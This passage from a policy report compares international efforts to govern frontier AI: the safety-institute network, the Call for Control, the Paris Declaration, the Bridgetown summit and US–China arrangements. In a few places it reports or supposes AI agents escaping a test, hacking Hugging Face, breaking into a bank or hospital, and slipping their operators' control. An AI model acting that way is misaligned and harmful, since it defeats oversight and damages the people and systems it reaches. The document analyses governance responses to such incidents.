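This is close to what the bodies already do, so it would take little extra effort, but they lack agreed ways to pass work on to each other. The network could decide, for instance, that any method its members had used successfully for a year would go to SC 42 through a national standards body. An ISO standard would suit rules for calculating a margin of error, which rarely change, but not token budgets, which could become too small for newer models before the vote.

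The network and the OECD could agree on a similar hand-over for the Kenyan incident. Whoever learned of the incident first would send a short version of the OECD's form to all ten institutes within two days. One institute would try to reproduce the agent's behaviour, and the OECD would keep the public record once the danger had passed. Ten contact addresses and a rota would be enough to start, though confidentiality rules could still prevent the details from being shared.

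Each body can ignore a voluntary division of work, and several are already moving towards test methods, which attract attention and affect companies directly. At Evian, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed "a U.S.-led standards body" that would cooperate with other democracies. Brookings supported the idea on condition that governments and civil society take part and that the rules are enforceable. Such a body could make the network's guidance irrelevant within a year or two, because developers would have a strong reason to follow methods they had helped to write. It could also adopt that guidance as its starting point.

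A division of labour is the best of the four options to start with, and OECD hosting is the best next step if the UK gives up the coordinator's role. A merger would put the network's focus at risk to gain staff that hosting could also provide. The UN link is worth having in either case, because it would bring the institutes' evidence to countries without an institute.

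## Which governments would back a stronger body

Every option for strengthening the network, from an office at the OECD to a treaty, needs governments that will pay for it and accept its rules. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models. In November, nine governments signed a declaration in Paris that mentions the network by name, and two weeks later the UN Secretary-General called for talks on a global framework. Neither the US nor China signed the September call or the Paris declaration.

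By then AI was a routine subject for heads of government. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that speakers raised it in 128 of 194 statements at the UN General Assembly in September, compared with five delegations four years earlier. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) cites a later UN count of 135 leaders. But speeches don't commit governments to anything, so the texts that leaders signed are better evidence of what they would support.

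### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call on 21 September. In the text, which is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories make a different request of each of three groups:

- **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
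- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- **UN member states** should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, make verification possible and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

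The word "mandatory" has limited force because it appears in the Call's request to companies, which could make testing compulsory in their own protocols and later change them. Only a law can compel a company that doesn't want to be tested, and the signatories don't promise to pass one. The wording on the institution is weaker still, since a government could explore the idea and reject it without breaking its promise. The Call does not mention the network, and it gives the proposed institution no budget, deadline or power to stop a release.

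Reports disagree on how many countries signed the call because the list stayed open. On 21 September it had 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The next day the Dutch government published a version with 21 countries and the Commission (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). In October, Komaitis put the number at more than 30 countries. It is unclear which governments account for the increase.

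The first signatories included the Western allies Germany, Canada, Australia and Spain, as well as Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were not among them. France's absence made the headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

### The Paris Declaration

France produced its own text seven weeks later. President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video. The Élysée published the text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government called the Paris Declaration.

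This list grew too. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations as the signatories on 9 November. By the next morning, the list on Government.nl had nine governments, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK added. It had nine companies, as the Japanese developer Sakana AI no longer appeared, with no explanation on the page. On 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). There could be fewer than 18 countries if some sent two signatures, as Finland did for the Call.

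The versions also differ on verification. In the French and Dutch texts, the signatories want urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The Canadian text, which may be an earlier draft, leaves out verification. Governments that want a stronger body will need to know whether Canada agreed to include it.

The signatories use the language of commitment freely. Some of their promises would require them to do something, and others would not.

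| Subject | What the signatories promise | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting models down | Developers "commit" to build mechanisms for this, including during training and internal use | A commitment, and the most specific one |
| Disclosure | Developers "commit" to disclose a model's capabilities, limitations and known risks | A commitment, but they can choose the form |
| Whistleblowers | Policy makers "commit" to offer secure and confidential channels | A commitment for each government to carry out |
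| Evaluation findings | All "agree" to publish the non-sensitive ones in a standard format and to create a public repository | A commitment with no deadline, budget or host |
| National safety standards | All "commit" to strict compliance | A commitment that means little where no standards exist |
| Outside testing | Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Mostly at the developer's discretion |
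| A common framework for evaluation | All are "committed to establishing" one | An intention, since the content is still to be agreed |
| Harm across borders | Policy makers "recognize the need" for clear legal responsibility | An intention at most |
| The network | All "recognize" the role it can play | No promise of money, staff or authority |
| A new cooperation mechanism | All see value in "exploring" whether it would help | An intention to discuss it |

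The promise on shutdowns is useful because it covers unreleased models. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July had escaped from a test, so a rule limited to released products might not have covered them. OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed the declaration.

However, the declaration sets no penalty for breaking a promise. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Scott, 2026) found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text is too weak. The signatories also set no shared limits on risk. A developer could disclose a dangerous capability, build a shutdown switch, release the model anyway and still keep its main promises.

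The declaration is firmer than the Call on practical matters but more cautious about institutions. In September the signatories wanted to explore a body that could set standards and convene states. In Paris they agreed only to explore whether a "mechanism" for sharing information about incidents would help.

### The Bridgetown summit

The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. At its close, Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". According to allAfrica, the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that couldn't otherwise put these into practice. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted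 governments to develop it within a year.

The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity. Participants proposed that countries share regional pools of AI chips. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said they had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Finland's communications minister said the summit had heeded the September Call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

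None of this was a decision to open negotiations, and it is unclear which governments formally endorsed the Call to Action. A year would be very fast, since governments took 17 months to appoint the UN scientific panel's members after agreeing to create it, even though the panel has no power over anyone. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push.

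Bridgetown gave more attention than Paris to countries that buy AI but don't build it. According to Guterres, 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue in July had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. An interviewer asked Mottley whether a developer should have to pay after its agent broke into a Barbadian bank, and whether her government needed a "kill switch" for emergencies. She said yes to both and wanted the right to switch off a model to be a condition of sale.

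Macron told the summit by video that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to gain access to markets. A developer could ignore such a condition if Barbados set it alone, because Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people. The EU, the UK, Canada, Japan and Australia have about 700 million people between them, roughly twice as many as the US. If they all set the same condition, most developers would probably accept it.

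### How the signatories compare with the network

The network's members split almost evenly between the two texts. This table uses the 21 September list for the Call and the 10 November list for the declaration, so it omits governments that joined later.

| Network member | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | No |
| Canada | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Yes, through the Commission | No |
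| France | No | Yes |
| Japan | No | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Yes | No |
| South Korea | No | No |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes |
| United States | No | No |

Eight of the ten members supported at least one text, but only Canada supported both. The split seems to result more from who was organising than from disagreement about testing. France stayed out of the Nordic initiative and then launched its own. The UK also stayed out in September, when its prime minister, Andy Burnham, was already planning to broker a global agreement through the G20. Governments often prefer leading an initiative to joining someone else's, which could delay the creation of a single body even among countries that want one.

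Some of the strongest supporters are not in the network. The two lists together contain 24 countries, and nine of them have neither an institute in the network nor a link to it through the EU. Norway is one of the nine, although it co-sponsored the Call and signed in Paris. Finland is represented only through the EU AI Office. Admitting Norway would be an easy first step towards building political support for a secretariat or a charter, but the network has no published procedure for admitting members.

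The eight members that signed at least one of the two documents have most of the network's testing capacity. Of the institutes that ran models or variations in the 2025 agent exercise, only South Korea's belongs to a government that signed neither. If the eight split the $4 million annual cost of the secretariat estimated earlier, each would pay $500,000 a year instead of $400,000. They would have enough money and technical skill to go ahead without the other two.

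### The homes of the developers

Access to models is a harder problem, because most of the governments that signed lack authority over the leading developers. Canada has Cohere and France has Mistral. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American and did not sign the Paris text. Meta and the best-known Chinese developers did not sign it either.

For most signatories, mandatory testing would burden other countries' companies. The Call is therefore easy to sign, and a signature is weak evidence of what a government would do if one of its own developers failed a test. France's support for a strict body would be more convincing if France agreed that the body could delay a Mistral model.

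The companies' signatures partly make up for the missing governments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, three large American developers, signed in Paris and made promises that their own government did not. But their promise to support outside testing applies only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could argue that an American request to keep a model from foreign testers was one of those arrangements. Even if the declaration had existed in September, it probably would not have got Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute any sooner.

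### What the missing powers change

The US objects to international authority over AI more than to international discussion of it. France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a ministerial briefing on frontier AI on 23 September, the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting, but the US didn't sign. The current administration's position is compatible with a forum that compares test methods, but not with a body that sets thresholds or verifies compliance.

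China's absence is harder to explain. The Center on International Cooperation describes China's position at the Council as the opposite of the American one, yet China signed neither the Call nor the Paris text. China may want an international institution but dislike one that Western governments designed.

Of the proposals, the institution in the Call would suffer most if both the US and China stayed out. The UN General Assembly could vote to create it, but couldn't force either country to admit inspectors. The Security Council can impose binding duties, but either country can veto its decisions. The institution could still publish standards and call meetings, but much of the training it was supposed to verify would take place in countries it couldn't inspect.

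The Paris repository would lose less. The UK signed and has tested many of the leading American models, so the repository could include its non-sensitive findings, along with whatever OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish. Any institute can download and test many Chinese models without permission. The main losses would be the US centre's results, which it has already stopped publishing, and information about models that companies in either country haven't released.

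Guterres's proposed framework falls somewhere between the two. Common tests and help for poorer countries could go ahead without the US or China, but "independent evaluation and oversight" of the most advanced models would make little progress without them, because testers would need access that only those countries' companies and governments can give.

### The US-China deal on incidents

The Center on International Cooperation lists "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" among the developments of the General Assembly week in September. American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. None of these contacts set up joint testing.

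An agreement on AI incidents can be useful even if it doesn't cover testing. In 1972 the US and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop their ships and aircraft from colliding or provoking one another at sea. Their naval officers met regularly to discuss close calls, and neither side had to give up a ship or admit an inspector. If an AI agent from a Chinese company broke into an American hospital's computers, US officials might mistake it for an attack by the Chinese state. With a working channel between the two governments, China could tell them that the agent had escaped its operator's control and help to shut it down.

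Such a channel would do little for other countries. A Kenyan company harmed by an American AI agent would get no warning unless the US or China passed the information on. The Paris signatories want to agree on how to classify incidents, so the simplest way to link the two efforts would be for the US and China to use the same categories. The deal would compete with a wider body if the US used it to argue that AI needed no diplomacy beyond talks with China.

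### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China favors a more ambitious institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and Xi Jinping promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. China presented it as a way to share technology, help developing countries build their own capacity, and align national rules and technical standards. The proposal fits Tabassi and colleagues' description of a wider Chinese interest in alternative institutions.

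The proposal would compete most directly with the Bridgetown agenda. A government with few AI specialists has good reason to prefer an organisation that offers models, chips and training over a network that offers a guide to scoring tests. Such a government could also belong to both, since neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration prevents a signatory from joining a Chinese-led body.

Rivalry between the groups would be harmful if each developed its own tests. A hospital in South Africa might learn that a model had passed in Shanghai and failed in London. To find out why, testers from both groups could together repeat the network's pilot exercise on a model that anyone can download.

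The US would probably oppose doing this through the network, because NIST gives countering "authoritarian influence" as one reason for American participation. But an institute can run its own project without the network's consent. Singapore's institute would be a natural candidate, since it already leads much of the multilingual testing and its government signed the Call. There would also be little to steal if the questions and the model were public.

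### Starting with the willing

The case for waiting is that a body without the US and China would have rules only for countries that don't build the most capable models. Developers could also withhold products from members' markets, and the US might respond to tests of American models with trade measures or by leaving the network. The body could also adopt terms that neither the US nor China would later accept, since neither would have helped design it.

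But waiting could take years. Trump's term runs until January 2029, and even if a later president wanted a formal treaty, it would need the support of two-thirds of the US Senate. Meanwhile, governments would have to judge new models with their current arrangements. Both lists also show that starting small doesn't deter others from joining. The number of governments backing the Paris text rose from six to nine overnight, although a government risks little by joining a declaration and would be more hesitant to join an organisation that could inspect its companies.

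The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines shows what a coalition can do and how it can weaken. Canada and Norway helped lead the effort, and more than 150 countries joined, though the US, China and Russia did not. The US still hardly used such mines in the decades that followed. Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which all later signed the Call, left the treaty in the winter of 2025–26 because they felt threatened by Russia.

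A coalition on AI would face the same pressure if it made its members give up something that outsiders kept. If it blocked the release of a Canadian or French model while American and Chinese competitors went on sale, for example, its members would be at a disadvantage and domestic developers would lobby hard against the decision. Publishing findings, warning one another about incidents and testing public models wouldn't put members at such a disadvantage, so the willing governments have good reason to start on these tasks now. Limits on what developers may release will need at least some agreement from the US, and probably from China.

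The G20 is the most promising place to seek agreement between the US and China, because both are members. Burnham wants an AI compact during the UK's presidency in 2027, and after the Paris meeting the UK wanted to bring international AI standards to the G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 works by consensus, so a compact would probably be weaker than the Call. But even a short text in which the US and China accepted common test methods would give the network China's agreement to use the same measurements, which it has never had.

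The Paris repository will be an earlier and cheaper test of the signatories' commitment, and it doesn't need either of the missing powers. If the governments that promised it haven't paid for it by the end of 2027, they are unlikely to pay for inspectors.
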